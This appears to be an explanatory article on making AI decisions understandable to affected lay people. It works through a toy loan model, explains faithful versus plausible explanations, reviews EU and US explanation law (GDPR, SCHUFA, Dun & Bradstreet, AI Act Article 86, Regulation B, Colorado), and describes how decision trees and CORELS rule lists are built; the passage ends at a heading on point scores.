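# Explaining AI decisions to lay people: rules, decision trees, attention maps and post-hoc explanations

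## What does it mean to explain an AI decision to a lay person?

Explaining an AI decision means telling someone how a computer model reached an output that matters to them, such as a refused loan, a risk score in a bail hearing or a suggested diagnosis. The field that produces such explanations is called explainable AI, or XAI. Much of its work began as a way for engineers to inspect their own models, as Liao and Varshney note in *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021), and it is often unclear whether the results suit anyone else. Most people who face an AI decision are lay stakeholders, who have no training in machine learning but live with the decision, use it in their work or oversee the system behind it. Some laws now entitle them to an explanation, but what counts as one is less settled and depends on a few distinctions that people often blur.

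### Models, features and a refused loan

A predictive model is a procedure that takes in facts about a case and returns an estimate of something unknown, such as whether a borrower will repay. Engineers usually create the procedure by running a learning algorithm on past cases with known outcomes to find one that fits those cases well, rather than writing it by hand. Each input, such as income or age, is a feature. The unknown quantity is the target, and Molnar, in *Terminology*, a chapter of his textbook, describes the prediction as what the model "guesses" the target should be. Features arranged in rows and columns with headings an ordinary person recognises are called tabular data. The pixels of an X-ray are also features, but a single pixel means nothing to the patient.

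Suppose a lender's model uses three yes/no features: steady income, low debt, and no late payments. The model approves anyone who has no late payments and at least one of the other two features. Suppose also that all eight combinations are equally common among applicants.

| Steady income | Low debt | No late payments | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | approve |
| yes | no | yes | approve |
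| no | yes | yes | approve |
| no | no | yes | refuse |
| yes | yes | no | refuse |
| **yes** | **no** | **no** | **refuse** |
| no | yes | no | refuse |
| no | no | no | refuse |

The applicant in this example has a steady income, high debt and late payments. That puts her in the bold row, so the model refuses her. Nobody needs a special method to explain a model this small, which makes it a useful example because anyone can check an explanation against the true rule.

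In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) points out that "explanation" in this field refers to how a model works, not how the world works. Even a perfect explanation could tell the applicant that her late payments led to the refusal, but not whether people with late payments default more often.

She also has to know what the features mean. The literature review in *The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI* (2025) found that people want to understand the input data as well as the model's behaviour, including how each feature is measured and what range of values it can take. If an explanation only names "late payments", she can't tell whether a payment counts as late after one day or after ninety. If it only names "steady income", she can't tell whether a freelancer's income qualifies.

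### Black boxes

Real models are seldom as easy to read as the table. Rudin distinguishes two reasons for calling a model a black box. It may be too complicated for any human to follow, as deep neural networks tend to be, or it may be secret because a company owns it. Her example of a secret model is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict whether a person will be arrested again. Its calculation draws on more than 130 factors.

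If a company makes decisions with a short secret formula, a court could in principle order it to publish the formula, and people could then see how the decisions are made. But publishing the millions of numbers inside a neural network would leave people hardly any better informed.

Another barrier is the reader's own lack of technical knowledge. *How the machine thinks*, a 2016 article by Jenna Burrell, lists technical illiteracy as a separate form of opacity, alongside secrecy and the opacity that comes from the nature and scale of machine learning. A formula that is clear to an engineer may be incomprehensible to the person it concerns. So "the model is open" and "the applicant can understand it" are separate claims that need separate evidence.

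### Kinds of explanation

An interpretable model is, in Rudin's phrase, "constrained in model form" so that people can follow its actual computation. The loan rule qualifies because the sentence that describes it is the model. A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate procedure that someone runs afterwards. For example, a bank whose neural network has refused the applicant might run a second program that varies her details, records how the output changes, and reports that her late payments mattered most. According to *Methods Overview*, another chapter of Molnar's textbook, engineers achieve interpretability by design through their choice of learning algorithm, and they apply post-hoc methods after training.

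Rudin thinks high-stakes decisions should rest on interpretable models. This claim needs its own argument, and it is hard to apply to some kinds of system. Leonelli (2026), in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, accepts her criticism of post-hoc methods but observes that public bodies, courts and hospitals are now building on large language models (LLMs), and that "one cannot replace an LLM with a decision tree."

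Explanations also differ in how much they cover. A local explanation accounts for one decision, such as "The model refused you because of your late payments." A global explanation describes the model's behaviour as a whole, such as "The model refuses everyone with late payments, and everyone who has neither a steady income nor low debt." Both are true of the loan model, but an applicant who hears only the local explanation doesn't learn how the lender treats people with clean records. The global explanation accounts for a particular refusal only when combined with the applicant's facts.

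The distinction between plausible and faithful explanations causes the most trouble. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. Suppose the lender tells the applicant that her debt is too high. This explanation is plausible, since lenders worry about debt and she has a lot of it, but it is unfaithful because the model rejects anyone with late payments, whatever their debt. She might spend a year paying down the debt, apply again with the same late payments on file, and be rejected again.

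Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and assumes the explanation reflects the model's reasoning. They think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case here, because the judge acts on it. They argue that people cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful by inspecting it, because anyone who understood the model well enough to tell would not need the explanation. Asking people whether an explanation seems right therefore measures only its plausibility.

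An explanation can match a model's outputs and still misdescribe how the model produced them. Rudin gives the example of a model that predicts rearrest from age and criminal history but does not use race. Both features correlate with race in the American datasets she has worked with, so a second model could imitate the predictions fairly accurately with a rule that gives race as the reason for expecting an arrest. A defendant or lawyer who relied on that rule would wrongly believe that the original model used race.

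Any explanation simpler than the model leaves something out, so Jacovi and Goldberg prefer to ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given use rather than demand perfect faithfulness. They also argue that models labelled "inherently interpretable" need to be checked before the label is accepted. Faithfulness is hard to check. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on language models, says that researchers use indirect tests that rest on different assumptions and can give different results, and it treats measuring faithfulness as an open problem.

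### From expert systems to explainable AI

The earliest explanations were drawn from a program's own rules. MYCIN, built at Stanford in the 1970s to advise physicians on infections, used if-then rules supplied by medical experts. When the program requested a fact, such as whether the patient had caught the infection in hospital, the physician could type WHY to see the relevant rule in English, with the conditions already met and the conclusion that depended on the answer. Typing HOW displayed the rules behind an earlier conclusion; Scott, Clancey and colleagues reproduce such a session in *Methods for Generating Explanations*. These commands developed from a debugging command, according to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a chapter in the MYCIN team's history of the project. A later survey of 200 physicians ranked high-quality explanations first among the requirements for such a system.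 But MYCIN had no record of why a rule held, the same chapter notes, so it could only print the rule. Systems of this type proved too brittle for real-world problems, and the machine-learning models behind AI's later success performed well but were opaque, according to Gunning and Aha in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*. DARPA, the US military's research agency, drew up its explainable AI programme in 2015 and ran it from 2017 to 2021, according to Gunning, Vorm and colleagues (2021). The programme aimed to help users understand AI systems, trust them to the right degree and manage them. Its user studies had 12,700 participants, according to Turek's DARPA slides, *Explainable AI (XAI)*.

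### Who needs an explanation, and for what

DARPA's intended user was someone who relies on an AI system to do a job. Gunning and Aha mention an intelligence analyst deciding which alerts to pursue and an operator sending out an autonomous vehicle. The refused borrower, by contrast, did not choose the system and may never see it. Researchers divide audiences in several ways, and *The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation* (2025) reports one scheme of users, developers, affected parties, deployers and regulators. Developers can usually read the code, so decisions are harder to explain to the people affected, the professionals who work with the output and the regulators.

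The affected person wants to understand the decision and then do something about it. Liao and Varshney give two such uses. Recourse is what a person can change about themselves to get a better decision next time, and contestability is the ability to show that a decision was wrong and have it reversed. These call for different information. If the applicant's late payments are real, she needs to know that they count against her. If they belong to somebody else with the same name, she needs the record the lender used, and advice on paying bills promptly is useless. Leonelli sets a stricter test for contestability, which is that the person must be able to examine the reasoning, find a specific point of disagreement and base a challenge on it.

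In *Information That Matters*, Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2024) studied what lay people ask about AI systems. They let 24 people with little or no experience of AI question a researcher for half an hour before voting on whether to adopt a system. Half of them discussed an Austrian algorithm for scoring job-seekers' chances of employment, which a private company had developed for the public employment agency but which never went into live use. The others discussed a wristband that raises an alarm when an elderly wearer falls. In the employment case, people asked which features the algorithm used, how much weight each one had and why it was included. Most of these questions came before the researchers handed out a list of prepared questions. One job-seeker asked, "Is there such a thing as a right of appeal?" In both cases, people asked about mistakes and limits.

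Participants, especially those who saw the system as risky, also asked why anyone wanted it. Schmude and colleagues use an old philosophical example to show why this sort of question is different. An alarm clock buzzes because a circuit closed, because its makers designed it to go off at a set time, and because its owner wants enough time before work. All three explanations are correct. Methods that analyse a model's computation give an explanation close to the one about the circuit. Analysing the loan model will not reveal why the lender decided to automate its lending, so someone at the lender has to explain that. The study was small, and its participants were assessing a system before it was introduced, so it is better evidence of what people want to know at that stage than of what they want to know after a refusal.

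**The professional using the output** has to decide when to overrule it. Employment counsellors are experts in their field but laypeople in machine learning, and under the Austrian scheme they could have changed a job-seeker's classification if they gave a reason. To do that well, a counsellor must know what information the model lacks. Rudin's example is again COMPAS, which leaves out the seriousness of the current crime. Judges are supposed to weigh that seriousness together with the score themselves, and she suspects that many do not know it is missing. Gunning and Aha's list of questions for such users includes "When do you fail?" and "When can I trust you?", and a reason for one output does not answer either. The danger for these professionals is over-reliance, which means accepting an AI's output when it is wrong.

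Professionals may want something else from an explanation, though. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) cites a survey in which clinicians saw explainability as "a means to justify their clinical decision-making". A plausible explanation works very well for justifying a decision, whether or not it is faithful to the model, and a doctor who uses it that way has no particular reason to look for the model's errors.

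**The regulator** has to check the whole system. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), a survey of empirical studies, describes the task as auditing for compliance on matters such as fairness, safety and privacy. Local explanations are of limited use for this. Every refusal letter a lender sends could be accurate while the model turns down one group of borrowers far more often than another, and only the pattern across many decisions would show it. The Financial Stability Institute's *Managing explanations* (2025) warns that the limited explainability of complex models creates difficulties for both banks and their supervisors. In August 2025 the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements, together with regulators in Hong Kong and Britain, announced a project to build prototype tools for explaining banks' models, according to A&O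 Shearman's *BIS Innovation Hub launches Project Noor to explain AI models* (2025).

One document is unlikely to serve all these readers. Regulators and auditors often require rigorous, formal documentation, and *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) warns that this can conflict with the simplicity end users want. An auditor of the loan model would ask for all eight rows of the table, the data behind them and the rate of wrong decisions in each. The applicant needs one row, in words she can follow, and a way to find out whether the late payments on her file are hers.

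## What does the law require people to be told?

The explanation the refused loan applicant can demand depends on where she lives. In the European Union (EU), her main right comes from data protection law, and she has to ask for the explanation. In the United States, credit law entitles her to the reasons for a refusal whether a model or a person made the decision. Legislators have since added duties specific to AI, but several do not yet apply as of December 2026. For example, most of the EU AI Act's special rules for "high-risk" systems, which include credit scoring, start later.

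| Law | Who receives the explanation | What it must cover | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15(1)(h) and 22 | A person subject to a solely automated decision, on request | The logic involved, its significance and consequences | Applies |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | A consumer whose credit assessment involved automated processing, on request | The assessment, its logic and risks, and its effect on the decision | Applies since 20 November 2026 |
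| AI Act, Article 13 | The organisation using a high-risk system | How to interpret and use the output | Starts in December 2027 or August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 86 | A person affected by a decision based on certain high-risk systems, on request | The AI's role and the main elements of the decision | Applies since 2 August 2026, with uncertain effect |
| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B | A refused credit applicant | The specific principal reasons | Applies |
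| Colorado SB 26-189 | A consumer who receives an adverse outcome | The tool's role in the decision | Starts on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit delays it |

### The GDPR and the SCHUFA judgment

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. One example in the preamble is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. But the exceptions are wide. A company may decide automatically if this is necessary for a contract, if a law authorises it or if the person explicitly consents. When the company relies on a contract or on consent, it must at least let the person have a human intervene, give their point of view and contest the decision.

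Article 15(1)(h) gives her a right to the information she needs for that. If she asks, the company must tell her that it makes automated decisions and give her "meaningful information about the logic involved". The word "explanation" appears only in the non-binding preamble, so legal scholars argued over whether a right to explanation existed at all. *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?* (Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues, 2024) traces this debate back to 2017.

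Many lenders buy scores from a credit agency, which also used to offer a way around the rules. The agency could say that it only calculated a number, and the lender could say that its own staff made the decision, so neither owed an explanation of the score. The Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, closed this gap on 7 December 2023 in *SCHUFA Holding*. A woman in Germany had failed to get a loan and asked SCHUFA, a large credit agency, how it had scored her. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. The Court ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, in which case the agency owes her the information.

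If a loan officer really weighs the score against other evidence and sometimes departs from it, the decision is not solely automated, and the GDPR does not guarantee an explanation. Austria's scheme for scoring job-seekers would raise this problem, since counsellors could have changed a classification.

### What the explanation must contain

SCHUFA settled who owes the explanation but not what it must contain. The Court of Justice of the European Union addressed that on 27 February in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month mobile contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated her as a poor credit risk. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic of the assessment. The agency challenged the order in court, citing trade secrets, and lost in October 2019. It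 still gave her nothing more, and the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the judgment, decided that she already had enough information. CK sued again, and the Viennese court hearing her case referred it to the Court of Justice, which ruled more than five years after her first court victory.

Dun & Bradstreet had told CK that it gave certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting", and it had sent her a score. According to the Viennese court, this information indicated that her credit standing was very good, although the actual assessment had concluded the opposite. This strongly suggests that the explanation was unfaithful. CK had reason to suspect this only because the explanation clashed so badly with the refusal.

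The Court held that CK has "a genuine right to an explanation". Dun & Bradstreet must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a concise and intelligible form that lets her understand which of her data it used. If the actual assessment differed from the one it had described, it must also explain the difference.

Publishing the algorithm does not satisfy this duty. An expert appointed by the Viennese court had proposed disclosing CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor, and the intervals within which different data receive the same value. The expert also wanted the agency to list the scores it had produced with the same calculation in the six months before and after CK's score, so that she could check the explanation. The Court of Justice did not adopt this list, ruling that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description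 of every step would be concise and intelligible enough. But the complexity of the calculation does not excuse a company from explaining it. A bank that uses a neural network can't simply send the applicant millions of numbers or refuse to explain because nobody understands them.

The Court suggested that the Viennese court could find it sufficiently clear to tell CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. This is a counterfactual explanation, which a program can find by searching for altered inputs that change the output. The lender in the loan example could write, "We would have approved you if you had no late payments." This sentence is short, reveals little of the model, and is true, because removing the late payments moves the applicant from the bold row of the table to a row that ends in approval. But it omits that the approval would also have depended on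 her steady income, so it is debatable whether one such sentence describes a "procedure". The Court said only that a national court "could" accept such an explanation for this kind of profiling.

Austrian law had generally denied people access whenever it would reveal a business secret, but the Court rejected that blanket exclusion. A company that believes an explanation would expose a trade secret, or other people's data, must give the protected information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides case by case how much the person may see. The ruling entitles the applicant to check that the lender's data about her are correct, but it doesn't specify any materials she could use to test the explanation against the model. In practice, that test falls to the authority or the court.

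### A newer right for credit applicants

The EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive is wider than the GDPR in one respect. Article 18(8) applies whenever a creditworthiness assessment *involves* automated processing of personal data, so a lender can't avoid it by having an employee approve each result. The applicant can ask for a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. She can also give her view and request a review of the assessment and the decision.

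The directive covers most consumer loans but not mortgages. It takes effect through national laws, which member states had to apply from 20 November 2026. Courts have had hardly any time to interpret it, so it is unclear how much detail a "comprehensible" explanation needs. The reasoning in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* is an obvious starting point, because the directive also refers to the "logic" of the processing.

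### Did the EU postpone Article 86?

The AI Act separates providers, who develop a system or put it on the market, from deployers, who use it. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul, 2026) describes three layers of explanation duties for high-risk systems. Providers must prepare technical documentation on the system's design, logic and performance. They must also give deployers instructions that help them supervise the system and interpret its output. Deployers must explain individual decisions to the people affected.

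Only the last of these duties, in Article 86, is owed to the loan applicant. Article 13 requires providers to make a system transparent enough for deployers, such as a bank, to interpret its output. The bank could receive good instructions under Article 13 and still tell its customers nothing about them.

Both articles were originally due to apply to credit scoring from 2 August 2026. On 16 June 2026 Parliament approved a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI, by 423 votes to 57 with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) press release. The amendments took effect on 27 July. Legislators said they were delaying the rules because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, objects that the changes are mostly cosmetic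 and only give Brussels more time.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postpones Sections 1, 2 and 3 of the Act's Chapter III. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, which include credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain regulated products. The delay covers Article 13 (in Section 2) and the duty under Article 26(11) (in Section 3) to tell people that a high-risk system is making or assisting with a decision about them.

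The Omnibus did not postpone Article 86 itself. The article is in Chapter IX, and the Omnibus amends nothing between Articles 77 and 95, so the general starting date of 2 August 2026 applies. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) also shows that date as unchanged, except for provisions with their own dates.

It is unclear whether anyone can use the right yet. According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, the right belongs to people affected by a decision based on "a high-risk AI system listed in Annex III". But Article 6(2), which classifies those systems as high-risk, is in Section 1, which has been postponed. A loan applicant could argue that Annex III already identifies credit scoring clearly enough for the right to apply, and her lender could reply that no system on the list is legally high-risk until Article 6(2) applies.

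Under Article 111(2), the Act applies to operators of high-risk systems already on the market before the high-risk rules start only if those systems later undergo significant design changes. A scoring model in use today would belong to that group. The preamble to the Omnibus extends this grace period to further units of the same type and model, as long as the design stays the same. Systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline of 2 August 2030. On a literal reading, then, the applicant can't count on Article 86 in December 2026, and she may not be able to after December 2027 either if her lender keeps the old model.

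Even once the right works fully, it applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right. An AlgoSoc article argues that Article 86 may have limited practical impact because it "lingers in the shadow" of the GDPR. But Article 86 does not require the decision to be solely automated, so it could still help someone such as a job applicant rejected by a recruiter who relied on CV-sorting software. The European consumer organisation BEUC (2026), which campaigned for the right, wants these explanations to let consumers challenge decisions effectively, a more demanding goal than informing them.

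### Reasons for refusal in the United States

The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act long predates modern AI and makes no exception for it. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, a lender that refuses an application must send an adverse-action notice, normally within 30 days of receiving the completed application. The notice must either state the reasons or tell the applicant that she can request them.

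A lender's reasons must be specific and must be the principal ones. The lender can't just say that an applicant failed to reach a qualifying score or didn't meet its internal standards. The official commentary on the regulation advises that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help. If the lender used a scoring system, the reasons must come from factors it scored, even when an applicant would struggle to see what a factor has to do with repaying a loan. But the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It may write "length of residence" without adding that the applicant's was too short.

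In 2022 and 2023 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, issued two circulars applying these rules to complex algorithms. According to a summary by the law firm Krieg DeVault, a creditor can't excuse non-compliance by saying its technology is "too complicated or opaque to understand". The 2023 circular added that lenders can't tick the nearest reason on the regulator's sample form if it doesn't reflect the real one.

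The CFPB's *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025) withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents. The agency called the withdrawal "not necessarily final" while it reviewed the documents. It also said it would limit its enforcement to what statutes require and give low priority to acting against companies that did not follow the withdrawn guidance. These changes weakened federal supervision, but the Act and Regulation B still require lenders to give specific reasons. Other regulators can enforce that duty against many lenders, and applicants can sue. However, current CFPB guidance no longer states plainly that a model's opacity is no defence for failing to give those reasons.

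Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 and replaced it on 14 May 2026 with a narrower one, SB 26-189. The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by Elon Musk's company xAI delays it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026). It covers automated tools that "materially influence" decisions about matters such as loans, jobs, housing and health care. After an adverse outcome, the organisation must explain the tool's role in the decision and offer meaningful human review (DLA Piper, 2026). The explanation is due within 30 days, and civil penalties can reach $20,000 per violation (Bright Defense, *Colorado Rewrites Major AI Law Ahead of January 2027 Rollout*, 2026).

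What people learn from an explanation of the tool's "role" depends heavily on rules that Colorado's attorney general must adopt by the date the law takes effect, according to Lowenstein Sandler. A notice that a score "was one factor in our decision" describes the tool's role but doesn't explain why the decision was made. Colorado also dropped several duties that concerned the system as a whole, including risk programmes, impact assessments and a duty to use reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination (Morrison Foerster, 2026).

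### What people and regulators receive

An American who is refused a loan usually receives a short list of standard phrases, which lenders call reason codes. Regulation B's sample form includes reasons such as delinquent credit obligations and excessive obligations in relation to income. If the lender used a credit bureau's score, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires the lender to disclose the score and the key factors that lowered it.

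Many reason codes come from scorecards, models that award points for each feature and add them up. The loan rule can be written as a scorecard that gives two points for no late payments, one for a steady income and one for low debt, and approves anyone with at least three points. It gives the same output as the original rule in all eight rows of the table. The applicant has one point, for her income.

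One method that the commentary on Regulation B accepts is to compare an applicant's points on each feature with the average for all applicants, then report the largest shortfalls:

- **Late payments:** the average is one point and she has none, so she falls short by one.
- **Debt:** the average is half a point and she has none, so she falls short by half.
- **Income:** the average is half a point and she has one, so there is no shortfall.

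A notice with two reasons would list late payments first and debt second. This is accurate about the calculation, since she did lose a point for debt. But the notice doesn't show that paying off the debt would only bring her to two points and another refusal, whereas clearing the late payments would bring her to three. If the lender uses a neural network, there are no points to compare, so the lender has to get its reasons from a post-hoc method.

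Some Europeans who asked for an explanation have received less than this, including CK and the woman who asked SCHUFA about her score. Their cases show that a credit agency could leave someone without a usable explanation for years, even though the right to one was already in force. They can't show what a typical answer looks like, because they reached court through the two people's dissatisfaction with the answers they got.

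Regulators can get much more information than applicants can. Under the GDPR, data protection authorities can demand all the information they need from a company, including material the applicant may never see. Once the postponed parts of the AI Act apply, providers of high-risk systems must keep technical documentation that shows compliance, although smaller companies may use a simplified form. The Omnibus also revised Article 77 so that bodies protecting fundamental rights, such as equality authorities, can obtain documentation through the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act. They could use it to look for patterns across many decisions.

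### Does the law require faithful explanations or interpretable models?

None of these laws uses the word "faithful", but some come close to requiring faithful explanations. The Court of Justice calls for an explanation of the procedure "actually applied", and the commentary on Regulation B calls for the actual reasons for a refusal. A lender that cited an applicant's debt when only her late payments mattered would have trouble meeting either standard. Article 86 is vaguer, because a company could clearly describe "the main elements of the decision" without showing that its description matches the model's computation. None of the laws sets a test or a minimum score for faithfulness.

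The methods available to companies may not meet even the loose standard. Fresz and colleagues compared the properties of explanation methods with the requirements of several areas of European law, and found that each area requires something different. A loan applicant needs a local explanation, while product safety law requires a global one. Company directors who act on a model's advice need to be able to check it, because they remain liable for the result. The researchers conclude that current methods do not fully meet these requirements, especially for correctness (their term for faithfulness) and for estimates of how confident anyone should be in an explanation.

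Sovrano and colleagues rated ten widely used explanation methods from 1 to 5 on properties relevant to the AI Act. Five received the lowest mark for stability, meaning that they can produce different explanations for similar cases, or for repeated runs on the same case. One of the five was DiCE, which generates counterfactuals, the kind of explanation the Court of Justice suggested. Two people with nearly identical files could receive different advice from it. No method got full marks for completeness, which means covering everything that mattered to the output.

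These marks are expert judgements. ChatGPT produced the first estimates, and the researchers revised them using the literature. They warn that the marks only rank the ten methods against each other and do not prove legal compliance. The two reviews differ about SHAP, a popular method that assigns each feature a share of the output. Sovrano and colleagues gave it top marks on two aspects of faithfulness, while Fresz and colleagues say it does not necessarily produce correct explanations. This is partly because the top marks are for exact SHAP values, which can take so long to compute that companies often use approximations instead.

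No law in the table requires an interpretable model. A lender may use a black box as long as it can produce the required explanation, so Rudin's proposal to restrict high-stakes decisions to interpretable models would go further than any of these laws. The existing duties still favour interpretable models to some extent. The lender in the example can state its actual procedure in one sentence, while a lender with a neural network has to rely on a post-hoc method and bears the legal risk if the resulting explanation is wrong.

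## What do rule lists, point scores and decision trees show about a decision?

Rule lists, point scores and small decision trees are appealing because they need no post-hoc explanation. A lender that uses one can show a refused applicant the rules that led to her refusal. What she learns depends on how the model was built and how much of it she sees. Even if a tree gives the right answer in every case, the path to her refusal can include a condition that made no difference to the result.

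### Growing a decision tree

A decision tree is a series of branching questions that ends in a decision. Suppose a learning algorithm is given the eight rows of the loan table as past cases, but not the rule behind them, and must grow a tree that reproduces the outcomes. Traditional algorithms are greedy. They pick the question that best separates approvals from refusals at that step, split the cases by the answer, and repeat the process within each group, without changing earlier choices.

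To compare questions, the algorithm uses a measure of how mixed a group is. A common one is Gini impurity, which equals 1 − p² − q², where p is the share of approvals in the group and q is the share of refusals. It is 0 when everyone in the group has the same outcome and 0.5 when the group is evenly split. The loan table has three approvals and five refusals, so its impurity is 1 − (3/8)² − (5/8)², or 0.469.

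Asking about late payments puts four refused applicants in one group, with an impurity of 0, and three approved applicants and one refused applicant in the other, with an impurity of 0.375. The average impurity is 0.188. Asking about income works much worse, with an average of 0.438. The group with a steady income has two approvals and two refusals (0.5), and the group without one has one approval and three refusals (0.375). Asking about debt also averages 0.438. A greedy algorithm uses the question with the lowest average impurity, so it splits the applicants on late payments.

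Among the four applicants with clean records, income and debt separate the cases equally well, and the algorithm has to break the tie arbitrarily. If it takes income, it ends up with this tree:

1. Are there late payments? If yes, refuse. If no, go on.
2. Is the income steady? If yes, approve. If no, go on.
3. Is the debt low? If yes, approve. If no, refuse.

The tree has four end points, or leaves, and gets all eight cases right. To read it, a person answers the questions from the top until they reach a decision. The applicant in the example has late payments, so the first question leads straight to a refusal, and the tree doesn't use her income or debt.

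Greedy choices happen to work well here, but they can fail when two features matter only in combination. If a lender approved people who had exactly one of two features, neither question would reduce the impurity on its own, so a greedy algorithm would have no basis for choosing either. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, points out that CART, the classic tree-growing algorithm from 1984, has no overall objective and relies on rules of thumb for splitting and pruning. Rudin warned in her earlier article on black boxes that such methods might use 200 conditions where five would be just as accurate.

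### Trading errors against size

The alternative is to say in advance what a good model is and then search for the best one. Rudin uses this objective, which the algorithm tries to make as small as possible:

**share of past cases the model gets wrong + λ × size of the model**

The size might be the number of leaves in a tree or of rules in a list. The number λ (lambda) is the price of making the model bigger. If λ is 0.01, an extra leaf has to remove at least one error per hundred cases to be worth having. Three trees for the loan data show how the choice of λ works:

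| Tree | Share wrong | Leaves | Objective if λ = 0.05 | Objective if λ = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse everyone | 3/8 | 1 | 0.425 | 0.475 |
| Ask only about late payments | 1/8 | 2 | 0.225 | **0.325** |
| Ask all three questions | 0 | 4 | **0.200** | 0.400 |

The perfect tree has two more leaves than the two-leaf tree, which adds a penalty of 2λ, but it removes an error of 1/8. The two-leaf tree therefore scores better when λ is more than 0.0625.

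The two-leaf tree approves everyone with a clean record, including the applicant with no steady income and high debt whom the lender used to refuse. It doesn't use income or debt, so its explanations correctly never mention them. Whoever sets λ therefore also decides which reasons applicants can receive.

Finding the best tree is computationally hard, so early algorithms took shortcuts. Rudin reports that computers can now find accurate small trees in seconds or minutes, even for large datasets.

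### A rule list for predicting rearrest

A rule list is an ordered series of if-then rules in which the first that fits decides. The most discussed example came from CORELS, an algorithm that Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, ran on records from Broward County, Florida. It predicts whether a person will be arrested again within two years (strictly, whether they will face a new charge):

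1. If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

This is the whole model, and Rudin reports that it is as accurate on these data as the far longer COMPAS. The list predicts an arrest for a 30-year-old with five prior offences because of those offences. It predicts no arrest for a 19-year-old woman with no record because she meets none of the three conditions. Anyone can also see that it predicts an arrest for every man aged 18 to 20, even one who has never committed an offence, and a defence lawyer could object to that after reading the list once.

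Quoting a single rule can mislead, though, because each rule applies only to people who matched none of the earlier ones. The loan tree above is also a rule list, and its second rule is "otherwise, if the income is steady, approve". Someone who saw only that rule would think a steady income guarantees a loan, but the refused applicant has a steady income.

#### How CORELS avoids trying every list

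The Broward data covered 6,907 people. From 13 yes/no features, the researchers formed about 122 candidate conditions, each using one or two features. These conditions can form nearly 1.8 million lists of three rules and about 25 billion lists of five. CORELS uses branch and bound to find the best list without trying them all.

CORELS builds lists from the top, one rule at a time, and keeps track of the best complete list found so far. It scores each list by its share of errors plus a penalty of λ for each rule, so lower scores are better. Any error that the opening rules make is permanent, because later rules never apply to those cases. The errors and penalties of an opening therefore set a minimum score for every list that starts with it. If that minimum is no better than the best score so far, CORELS discards every list that starts with that opening.

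The loan data show how much searching this avoids. Suppose λ is 0.05 and each rule may use only one feature. The list version of the perfect tree has three rules and no errors, so it scores 0.15. A first rule about people with a steady income covers two approvals and two refusals, so it gets two of the eight cases wrong whichever outcome it predicts. Every list that starts with this rule scores at least 0.25 + 0.05, or 0.30, so the algorithm can reject them all without examining them. The same check eliminates every first rule except "if there are late payments, refuse".

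CORELS also excludes any rule that decides less than a share λ of the cases. Such a rule can't belong to the best list, because deleting it would lower the penalty by more than it could raise the error rate. With λ at 0.005 and about 6,200 people in the training data, this excludes any rule that decides fewer than about 31 cases. The algorithm also compares openings that contain the same conditions in different orders and keeps only the best order. Without this last step, Angelino and colleagues could not solve most problems of a realistic size. According to Rudin, the search took under a minute on the Broward data.

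When the search ends, CORELS has proved that no other list built from those conditions has a better objective value on those data. This guarantee doesn't extend to other conditions, another λ or new people. Angelino and colleagues ran the algorithm ten times, leaving out a different tenth of the records each time and using slightly finer age bands. Seven runs gave much the same three rules. The other three added a rule that predicts an arrest for people aged 23 to 25 with two or three prior offences. A 24-year-old with two prior offences would therefore get opposite predictions, each with a truthful explanation, depending on which records the researchers left out.

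### Point scores and additive models

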